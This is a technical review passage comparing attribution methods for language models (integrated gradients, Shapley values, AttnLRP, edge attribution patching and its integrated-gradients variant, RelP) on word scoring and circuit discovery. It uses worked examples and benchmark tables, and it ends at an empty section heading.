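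A high coefficient means that a head's attention helps to predict what happens when a word is removed, not that the head is part of a circuit. Basu and colleagues selected heads by patching, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not. The large coefficients also follow no consistent pattern across models. They cluster in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in the other two models.

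Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limitation of AT2. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, its heads will probably attend to words that support either one. AT2 can't separate the words that support "cat" from those that support "dog", whichever the model writes. Integrated gradients can, because one can apply them to the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", as with "Mary" and "John".

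### How close is AT2's strongest rival to Kernel SHAP?

AT2 performed about as well as a much slower method that fits a separate linear model to every example. That method hides a random selection of the tokens, records the probability of the response, repeats this up to 256 times and looks for one coefficient per token that best predicts the results. Kernel SHAP is also a regression on random ablations, so it is tempting to conclude that AT2 is as good as SHAP. The two regressions differ in several ways:

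- Kernel SHAP gives most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the words. The other method weights all its samples equally and hides each token with a probability of one half.
- Kernel SHAP requires the scores to add up exactly to the change in the output. The other method has no such requirement.
- The other method predicts the log-odds of the response instead of its probability, and adds a penalty (LASSO) that pushes small coefficients to zero.

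The three-word game from the section on SHAP shows the effect of the first two differences. Fitting all eight subsets with equal weights, and leaving out the penalty and the log-odds, gives these scores:

| Regression | "Mary" | First "John" | Second "John" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The ranking is the same, but the scores in the second row add up to less than the output of 3. Each of these scores is the average change in the output from adding the word, taken over all subsets of the other words instead of all orders. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value.

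On longer texts, the two methods use very different inputs, because hiding each token with probability one half almost never leaves a nearly complete text. AT2's coefficients come from the same kind of ablation, so its match with the slower method shows that attention can predict the effects of such ablations with little compute. The experiment doesn't establish whether AT2 would match SHAP scores.

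Training on such ablations gives AT2 an advantage on LDS. The top-5 drop is a fairer test, at least when the pieces are single tokens, because it removes only five tokens from a long text. AT2 did best on that test too, but it had still been trained on the effects of removing words, while the gradient norm had no training.

### Would integrated gradients have been a stronger rival?

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well several gradient methods score words, using seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets. The datasets cover yes/no questions, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech, and their texts range from tweets of about 78 tokens to passages of nearly 1,200. The comparison does not include selected attention heads, but the results show what a plain gradient misses.

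One of the methods was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention. Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the same input, and plain gradients count that input more than once. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input $x = 3$ produces a query $4x = 12$ and a key $5x = 15$, whose product is 180. Setting $x$ to zero would reduce the product by 180, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 360, because $x$ is counted once through the query and again through the key. AttnLRP corrects this by halving the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied.

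Integrated gradients also give the correct score in this example, 180, because the slope averages half its final value on the line from 0 to 3. They compute it by running the model on blended embeddings, while AttnLRP makes its correction on the actual text.

To test the scores, Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with spaces, one after another, beginning with the highest score. Their version of comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output, as a share of the original output, over the whole process. High values are good. Averaged over the six datasets, the results are:

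| Model | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

AttnLRP beat integrated gradients in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset tested with both methods. The exception was Qwen-2.5 3B on tweets, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 and AttnLRP 0.66. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that accounts for parts of the model compensating for one another, had an average score within 0.03 of AttnLRP's on each of the five models.

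Integrated gradients vary far more from model to model. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, their comprehensiveness was 0.51 on Gemma-2 2B and zero on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues also removed tokens in the opposite order, lowest score first, which should change the output little if the scores are good. A random ranking would give the same result in either order, on average. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the lowest-scoring tokens first cut the output by 63% on average, so the tokens that mattered must have been near the bottom of the ranking.

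The same problem appeared in a milder form elsewhere. In 23 of 42 combinations, working up from the bottom of the integrated-gradients ranking did more damage than working down from the top, so in each of those the method did worse than a random ranking on at least one of the two tests. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. AttnLRP had this problem in one of 30 combinations. A possible cause is that integrated gradients give large negative scores to tokens the model needs to process the prompt, such as the attention sinks that Liu and colleagues suspected of distorting the integration path.

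Some of the variation may come from the set-up. Edin and colleagues found integrated gradients far behind input × gradient on Qwen-2.5 1.5B and far ahead on Gemma-2. Liu and colleagues found the two methods level on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and also on Gemma-3 when they used padding tokens as replacements. The studies used different model versions, tasks and replacement tokens, so neither set of results shows how well integrated gradients performs in general.

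The Llama-3.1 8B row is the most relevant to the comparisons with selected heads, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this model and Basu and colleagues used its predecessor. On that model, integrating gradients along the full path raised comprehensiveness only from 0.41 to 0.47, while AttnLRP reached 0.65. Integrated gradients might therefore have narrowed the gap with the heads a little, but AttnLRP would have been a much stronger baseline.

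Edin and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of these results, along with all other methods that work by altering the input, because such methods require too much computation. Adding the tokens of an average BoolQ prompt one at a time, in a hundred random orders, would take about 118,000 forward passes. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, includes integrated gradients for small models but omits them for models with 7 billion parameters or more because they need too much memory.

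### Which examples in a prompt?

Integrated gradients have done better on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Here the scores are used to identify which examples influenced the answer. Datta, Wang and colleagues report in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that the scores reliably capture the influence of individual examples. They also find that later examples generally get higher scores, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

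A preference for later examples could still come partly from the scoring method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that attributions systematically favour certain positions and words. In its opening example, integrated gradients spread credit more evenly across positions than plain gradients do, but give full stops more credit than commas. Changing the order of the examples and measuring the effect on the answer would help separate the model's bias from the method's.

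Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, which tested whether attribution methods could identify the example that reveals most about the task. A simple method worked best, and gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. Finding that example may be harder than finding one that only influences the answer, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Neither study shows whether selected heads would do better.

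### Direct contests with integrated gradients and SHAP

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) compared integrated gradients with selected attention heads in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They constructed cases in which they knew how the model had used the text in its prompt, then checked whether the highlighted words revealed this. The experiments covered four scenarios, five models and four datasets. MechLight, which takes its highlights from attention heads selected for their role in using the context, was the most useful method in all four scenarios. They conclude that integrated gradients and ordinary attention weights "provide no value in making context usage transparent".

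This is better evidence than a match with labelled sources, because the researchers know both where the answer is and whether the model used the text. It is also the clearest case of selected heads outperforming integrated gradients. But MechLight's heads were chosen for what the test measures. They might not help find the word that made a classifier label a review negative, because that task doesn't require looking anything up. The result for integrated gradients may also depend on the reference input and the model, as it did for Edin and colleagues.

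SHAP has faced attention heads too, though not ones from a circuit. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small neural network called ExpNet to score words from the attention weights of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. It uses 24 numbers for each token: how much each head attends from BERT's summary token to the word, and how much it attends from the word to the summary token. ExpNet learned from words that people, or in many cases Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had marked as justifying a label. Mihaila trained it on two datasets at a time, tested it on the third and measured agreement with human markings. Higher F1 is better:

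| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had an advantage because it was the only method trained to imitate such markings. On CoLA, randomly chosen words scored higher than every method except ExpNet, probably because of the scoring rule. Mihaila marked the top 15 tokens from each of the other methods, but most CoLA sentences are shorter than that, so this must have marked nearly every token.

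More importantly, the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *ICE* found zero correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human markings in three models. Mihaila's results therefore show that attention contains enough information to imitate human highlighting, but not which method best identifies the words BERT used.

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) preferred integrated gradients to both SHAP and attention on film reviews, but judged the explanations by eye. The study's attention method also pools all the heads instead of selecting any. None of these studies compares SHAP with heads identified by patching, so the question remains open for SHAP.

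A ranked list of words also omits the connections between them, which may be the most useful information that heads can offer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking. The most important tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but scores for single tokens can't show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. An attention weight always connects two positions, so a well-chosen head could show the match. The contests don't measure this, because they grade only which words or sentences a method picks.

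## Do integrated gradients and Shapley values find better circuits when applied to heads?

Integrated gradients often find better circuits than a single gradient does, and on some tasks they beat exact patching. Most of the evidence concerns the connections between heads rather than whole heads. There is little evidence about Shapley values, because they take so many runs of the model that circuit researchers rarely compute them.

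### One gradient instead of thousands of patches

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, or connections from one component's output to another's input. Attention heads receive 31,320 of them, feed-forward networks 1,014 and the final output 157. Heads receive so many because each has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Patching the edges one at a time takes 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

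Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with an estimate. The idea is to treat each patch as a small change and use the gradient to predict its effect. For an edge from component $i$ to component $j$, the estimate is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the sender's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, $h_j$ is the receiver's input, and $f$ is the logit difference. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of everything before it, so patching the edge changes $h_j$ by exactly the difference between $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$. The slope is used to predict how far the logit difference will fall.

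The calculation takes one forward pass on each prompt, to save the outputs, and one backward pass, to get the slopes for all the receivers. Each edge then needs only a multiplication. Researchers call this edge attribution patching (EAP). To score a whole head, they instead use the slope with respect to the head's own output. Nanda estimates that in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with 1,200 heads, scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching them.

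Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that the EAP formula is essentially input × gradient, which scores words. The contrasting prompt replaces the blank reference. EAP therefore has the weaknesses of a plain gradient, and integrated gradients are the obvious remedy.

### Where the linear estimate fails

When Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the IOI task, they were accurate for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights. They were poor for the residual stream, the running total at each position that every layer adds to. Replacing it is a large change, and the model rescales it before each layer uses it, so a linear approximation predicts the effect poorly. The estimates were also poor for the first feed-forward network, which in GPT-2 Small works much like an extension of the embeddings. There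 are only about 50,000 tokens, so the slope between two of them may not be meaningful.

Attention has a further problem, because it multiplies queries by keys. In the example from the previous section, an input $X$ produces a query $4X$ and a key $5X$, and their product is

$$A = (4X)(5X) = 20X^2.$$

At $X = 3$ the product is 180, and replacing $X$ with 0 removes all of it. The slope is $40X$, so it rises from 0 to 120 between the two ends. The estimate depends on where one measures it:

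| Slope used | Value of the slope | Score ($3 \times$ slope) |
|---|---|---|
| At the original input, $X = 3$ | 120 | 360 |
| At the contrasting input, $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two ends | 60 | 180 |
| Average over the whole path (integrated gradients) | 60 | 180 |
| Average over five steps, ending at $X = 3$ | 72 | 216 |

A single gradient either doubles the effect or misses it entirely, depending on which prompt it is computed on. In practice, Hanna and colleagues use the original prompt, while Nanda's main version uses the contrasting one.

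Some performance measures have no useful gradient on the original prompt. KL divergence, for example, measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the unpatched model's. Without a patch the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

### EAP-IG step by step

Hanna and colleagues combine edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. On the example sentence, with the second "John" changed to "Sally" in the contrasting prompt, it works like this:

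1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component.
2. Make five blends of the two prompts' embeddings, evenly spaced, with the last one being the original prompt.
3. Run each blend forwards through the model, and then backwards to get the slope for every component's input.
4. Average the five slopes for each receiver.
5. Multiply each average by the change in each sender's output between the two prompts.
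6. Build the circuit backwards from the final output. At each step, add the edge with the largest score, ignoring signs, among those that lead into a component already in the circuit.
7. Test the circuit by running the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrasting prompt.

With embeddings $e$ for the original prompt and $\tilde e$ for the contrasting one, the score with $m$ steps is

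$$\text{score}_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\Big(\tilde e + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - \tilde e)\Big).$$

Five steps are far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for scoring inputs, and Hanna and colleagues got similar results with three. They suggest that so few are enough because the path between the two prompts is much shorter than the path between a sentence and a blank. In the example, 13 of the 14 tokens have the same embedding throughout. The contrasting prompt also settles which reference to use, since it is a real sentence that differs only in the respect under study. However, the path still passes through blends of "John" and "Sally", which are not words the model has ever read.

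Another version of the method blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings. It moves the outputs from their contrasting values to their original ones one layer at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model. In the benchmark results below, the version that blends embeddings appears as EAP-IG-inputs and the one that blends outputs as EAP-IG-activations.

Neither EAP-IG-inputs nor EAP-IG-activations follows the original definition of integrated gradients exactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with conductance, an earlier extension of integrated gradients to internal components. Conductance weights the slope at each step by how far the component moves in that step, while EAP-IG-inputs averages the slopes and then multiplies by the total movement. Suppose a component outputs $y = x^2$,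 the final output is $y^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The final output also rises from 0 to 1, entirely through $y$, so $y$ should score 1. Conductance and EAP-IG-activations both give 1, but EAP-IG-inputs gives two thirds because it counts the early steps, where $y$ hardly moves, as much as the later ones. EAP-IG-inputs, the most popular version for circuits, therefore lacks completeness, which is the main attraction of integrated gradients when applied to words.

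### Six tasks in GPT-2 Small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks, measuring how much of the model's performance each circuit recovered.

On IOI, exact patching clearly did best. Its circuits soon recovered more than 80% of the performance, while those from EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 60%, so integration made little difference. Scoring the edges by KL divergence instead of the logit difference eliminated the gap between exact patching and EAP-IG. Exact patching also did better on a test of gender bias in pronouns, but only for circuits of up to 500 edges.

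Integration helped on the other four tasks. On a scale where the full model scores 1, the gain was about 0.1 for completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and at least 0.2 for naming the country for a capital. The largest gains came on matching verbs to their subjects ("The keys on the cabinet are") and on naming the category a thing belongs to. On the verb task, EAP recovered nothing until its circuits had 1,000 edges. It had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward network, without which the rest couldn't work. Many of the heads it selected also had no inputs in the circuit, so the procedure removed them, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing was left.

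The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching more accurately than EAP, which would be a reason to expect it to find better circuits. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, always more strongly than EAP's. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately than EAP did. It did better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

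Much of the benefit also seems to come from using the gradients at both ends of the path rather than from integrating between them. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging two gradients, one on each prompt, and EAP-IG beat this only on the verb task. The product example suggests why, because when an effect is a product of two quantities that both grow at constant rates, averaging the slopes at the two ends already gives the exact answer.

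Their results also undermine the common practice of grading a circuit search by how many of the published heads it finds. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit recovered 0% of the model's performance. A circuit can include the right heads and still perform badly if it leaves out the connections they need.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

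Mueller and colleagues ran a wider comparison in *MIB*, using IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model could do every task. In the contrasting IOI prompts, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated name.

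These CMD scores on IOI measure how far the behaviour of a method's circuits is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. Zero is best. The last column is for a small model that the researchers trained to carry out IOI with a circuit they specified in advance. It shows the AUROC for telling that circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is best.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
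|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Single gradient on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
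| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output is close to the receiver's total input. It uses no interventions or gradients, and on Gemma and Llama it did worse than choosing edges at random.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs generally performs best, but on CMD it is only slightly better than plain EAP, averaging 0.068 compared with 0.075. Across all 11 combinations of task and model, it did better than EAP in four, worse in three and the same in four. Without IOI on Qwen, EAP would have a slightly better average. EAP-IG-activations did best on the known circuit but had the worst average CMD of the three methods, because it did badly on the science questions in Llama (0.30 on the easy set and 0.37 on the hard one, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for EAP).

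Integration looks much better on the benchmark's other measure, CPR, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. EAP-IG-inputs beat EAP in all 11 combinations. On IOI in Qwen, it scored 1.63, while EAP scored 0.26 and random edges scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD from those with the largest scores regardless of sign. Integrated gradients therefore seem more useful for identifying edges that help the model than for identifying all the edges that matter, whether they help or hurt.

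On some models, the choice of replacement value had a larger effect than integration. Computing EAP scores with average outputs instead of outputs from the contrasting prompt raised EAP's CMD on GPT-2 Small from 0.03 to 0.29. The test also uses contrasting prompts, so it favours scores computed with them.

In the rows for nodes, which seem most relevant to heads, integrated gradients beat a single gradient in 10 of the 11 combinations. But each node in these rows is a single number within a component's output, not a whole head. Mueller and colleagues chose such nodes because adding even one whole component would exceed the size limit for the smallest circuits. Nodes also score much worse than edges, partly because of how the benchmark counts a circuit's size. The benchmark therefore shows that integration improves the scores for these fine-grained nodes, but it doesn't show how well integration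 picks heads.

### How can an estimate beat the exact measurement?

EAP and EAP-IG both approximate exact edge patching, yet exact patching did far worse than either on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. First, they used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long, which makes its scores noisier. Second, exact patching measures what happens when one edge is missing, while a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once.

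An invented example shows how the second problem can favour integrated gradients. Suppose two edges carry values $a$ and $b$, and the output is

$$f = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Either edge alone can bring the output to 1, so patching just one changes nothing, and exact patching scores both edges 0. A search using these scores would leave out both edges, and the output would fall to 0. Integrated gradients raise $a$ and $b$ together. The output has a slope of 1 for each edge over the first half of the path and is flat over the second half, so each edge scores 0.5. Shapley values also give each edge 0.5, because the edge added first gets all the credit and each edge is first in half the orderings.

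This can't be the whole explanation. EAP uses a single gradient on the original prompt, which is zero in this example, so it would also give both edges 0. Yet EAP beat exact patching on Qwen by 0.15 to 0.49. The shortage of examples may account for more of that gap. Considering edges jointly doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. Mueller and colleagues tested a method that learns which edges to keep by switching many off together, and it did no better than EAP-IG-inputs on IOI and worse on the multiple-choice questions in Qwen.

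### Averaging several methods

If different methods make different mistakes, combining their scores might cancel some of those mistakes. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried this in a competition based on the benchmark. They averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those from edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. They set the mask's starting values from the EAP-IG-inputs scores.

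On the hidden test set, which covered IOI in two models and multiple-choice questions in one, this combination raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone to 1.83. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the combination found edges that are better at the task without making the circuits a better description of the model. The average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the match with the model's behaviour was already close and didn't improve.

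Averaging only the three gradient methods was less reliable. It raised CPR on IOI but lowered it from 1.15 to 0.79 on the multiple-choice questions. All three start from the same kind of gradient, so they probably share some of their errors.

Combining methods also doesn't solve the problem of variance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, found that circuits from EAP-IG changed with the data, the wording of the prompts and the search settings. Integrating along a path removes one source of error from each score, but it can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of prompts.

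### RelP changes the backward pass

Running the model at several points is one way to correct a misleading slope. Another is to change how the backward pass computes it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The rules are simple:

- Treat attention weights as constants.
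- Treat the factor by which the model rescales its numbers before each layer as a constant.
- Treat the curved part of each activation function as a constant multiplier.
- Halve the slope wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

AttnLRP also uses the last rule, so it gets the right score in the product example with a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues prove that the multiplications inside current models' feed-forward networks need the halving too, because without it each multiplication doubles the score of any path through it. With these rules, scores measured against zero add up to the output, as completeness requires, without integration.

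Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on IOI with 100 prompt pairs in eight models. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 with the ordinary gradient to 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which matter most for finding heads. One likely reason is that the ordinary gradient already works fairly well there, as Nanda found.

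RelP freezes the attention weights, so it gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for influencing the name movers' attention. EAP and EAP-IG do give them this credit, because their gradients pass through the queries and keys. A method could therefore estimate the effects of feed-forward networks very accurately and still underestimate the importance of the S-inhibition heads, which determine which name to avoid.

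Two studies have also compared RelP directly with integrated gradients, though not on heads. On matching verbs to subjects in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's circuits of autoencoder features were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation to find. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons in Llama-3.1 8B and found RelP better in almost every setting. About 200 neurons selected using RelP were enough to recover nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

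The results on larger components are less impressive. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's tasks for Llama-3.1 8B, its average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's, and EAP-IG-inputs was slightly worse at 0.10. They describe RelP as the best method there, but they reported the best of several RelP variants, which gives it a small advantage. Neither integration nor better propagation rules clearly improved on a single gradient for edges between whole heads and feed-forward networks in this model.

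### Correcting the score of a single head

*When Attribution Patching Lies* comes closer to testing heads themselves. It asks how accurately each method estimates the effect of patching one component at a time, and it corrects the estimate with a second-order term:

$$\text{effect} \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\, \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's output, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is a table of how quickly each slope changes as the component's output changes. In the product example, going from $X = 3$ to $X = 0$ means $\delta = -3$. The gradient alone gives a change of −360. Adding the second-order term, $\tfrac12 \times 40 \times 9 = 180$, gives −180, which is exact. The researchers found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change rather than from the component itself, so corrections based only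 on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

These are the errors on IOI for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects:

| Model | One gradient | With the correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
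| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Integrated gradients are much more accurate than a single gradient on every model they were tested on except Pythia-410M. In that model, the activations change so much that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

Better estimates changed the choice of heads only slightly. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a single gradient identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the corrected scores identified all 20. The missed head, L4H11, had the seventh-largest effect but ranked 27th without the correction. On the task about years, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%.

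But for single heads, both remedies take more computation than measuring the effect exactly. If the path changes only one head's output, then by completeness its integrated gradients equal the effect of patching that head, which can be measured with one forward pass. Approximating the integrated gradients in ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes, or 30 times the computation, using Nanda's estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. The result is also less exact. According to the paper, integrated gradients take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters, so exact patching should take less than one. The second-order correction also needs separate backward passes for every head.

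The results on Pythia-410M are odd for the same reason. More steps should bring integrated gradients closer to the true effect, but the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about four times as much computation. The number of steps can't explain the remaining error, so the method and the exact measurement may not measure quite the same change.

Gradients save computation when one backward pass covers thousands of components, as in EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and RelP. For choosing heads, it makes more sense to follow Nanda's advice and use the gradient estimates to draw up a shortlist, then patch the heads on it. The paper's score for flagging unreliable estimates could help by adding heads like L4H11 to the shortlist. The paper also mentions a related method, Guided-AP, which patches a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest.

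### Shapley values for heads, queries, keys and values

The example with $\min(1, a+b)$ suggests that when heads do the same job, Shapley values would handle them better than patching them one at a time. But Shapley values take many forward passes to estimate. A hundred random orders already require a lot of computation for the heads of GPT-2 Small, and in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, they take about 102,000 passes per prompt. Edges require even more computation. A single order of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges takes as many passes as exact patching of every edge, and gives only a noisy estimate.

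EAP-IG needs about a dozen passes and has part of the same advantage, because it moves everything that differs between the prompts at once. Integrated gradients are the Shapley values of infinitely many tiny steps, so when EAP-IG moves all the heads in a layer together, it divides their joint effect among them much as Shapley values would. The two methods can still give different results, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

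Shapley values are practical to compute when there are few players. Dividing a head's effect among its query, key and value channels involves only eight combinations. Doing this exactly for every head in GPT-2 Small takes 1,009 forward passes per prompt, seven for each head plus one ordinary run that they all share.

Take an invented name-mover head, with a contrasting prompt that contains three unrelated names. Each channel comes either from the original prompt or from the contrasting one, and the table shows how much of the head's contribution to the logit difference survives:

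| Channels from the original prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|
| None, or any one channel alone | 0 |
| Query and key | 0 |
| Key and value | 0 |
| Query and value | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

Without the original values, the head has no "Mary" to copy. Without the original query, it has no information about which name to avoid, so it copies both equally. With the original values and query but the wrong keys, it can still find "Mary" by its position in the sentence, though less reliably. The Shapley values are 1.33 for the query, 0.33 for the key and 1.33 for the value, which add up to 3. Starting from the original prompt and patching one channel at a time gives 3, 1 and 3, which add up to 7.

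The Shapley values don't show that the query and value are useless without each other. Like a single score per word, a single score per channel can't capture this kind of dependence, so the table of eight combinations is more informative than the three scores that summarise it.

The split also depends heavily on the contrasting prompt. If that prompt only changes the second "John" to "Alice", the keys and values at "Mary" and the first "John" stay the same because they come before the change. The query then gets almost all the credit for a name mover's choice between the two names. If the prompt uses three unrelated names instead, the values matter as well. Both results are correct, but only the first isolates the path through which the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers.

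EAP identifies which head sends the information as well as which channel receives it, which Shapley values for one head's channels can't do. It treats queries, keys and values as separate receivers, so it directly scores the edge from each S-inhibition head to each name mover's query. The same three passes score every other edge.

Apart from the computation they require, Shapley values may be misleading because they rely on mixed states of the model. Most of the combinations take roughly half the heads' outputs from one prompt and the rest from the other, and no sentence would put the model in such a state. SHAP has the same problem with words when it keeps a random half of a sentence. Patching a single head disturbs the model much less. EAP-IG's blended inputs are also artificial, but every head responds to the same one.

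## What happens when heads can stand in for one another?

Suppose a model has two components, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are both on (1) in the actual run and both off (0) in the reference. If either one alone is enough to produce the output, the model computes OR, which is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. If both are necessary, it computes AND, which is $x_1x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 in either case, but the methods divide the credit differently:

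| Score for each component | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when it is removed and the other stays on | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient with both on | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when it is restored and the other stays off | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

For OR, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when both components are on. Integrated gradients raises both together from 0 to 1, so the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages ½. For AND, the slope is $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages ½. Shapley values average over the orders in which the components can be added. In each order, all the credit goes to the first component added for OR and the last for AND, so each component again gets ½.

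As in the earlier $\min(1, a + b)$ example, integrated gradients and Shapley values credit redundant components that single ablation misses. But a component gets the same score of ½ whether the other component is a backup (OR) or a necessary partner (AND). Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know which, because removing one component works only in the AND case.

Each component's credit also shrinks as the number of backups grows, because $n$ interchangeable components each get $1/n$ of their joint effect. The IOI circuit has three name-mover heads and eight backups. If all 11 were interchangeable, each would get an eleventh of their joint effect, and an unrelated head that contributed a tenth of that effect on its own would rank above all of them.

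### Compensation after ablation

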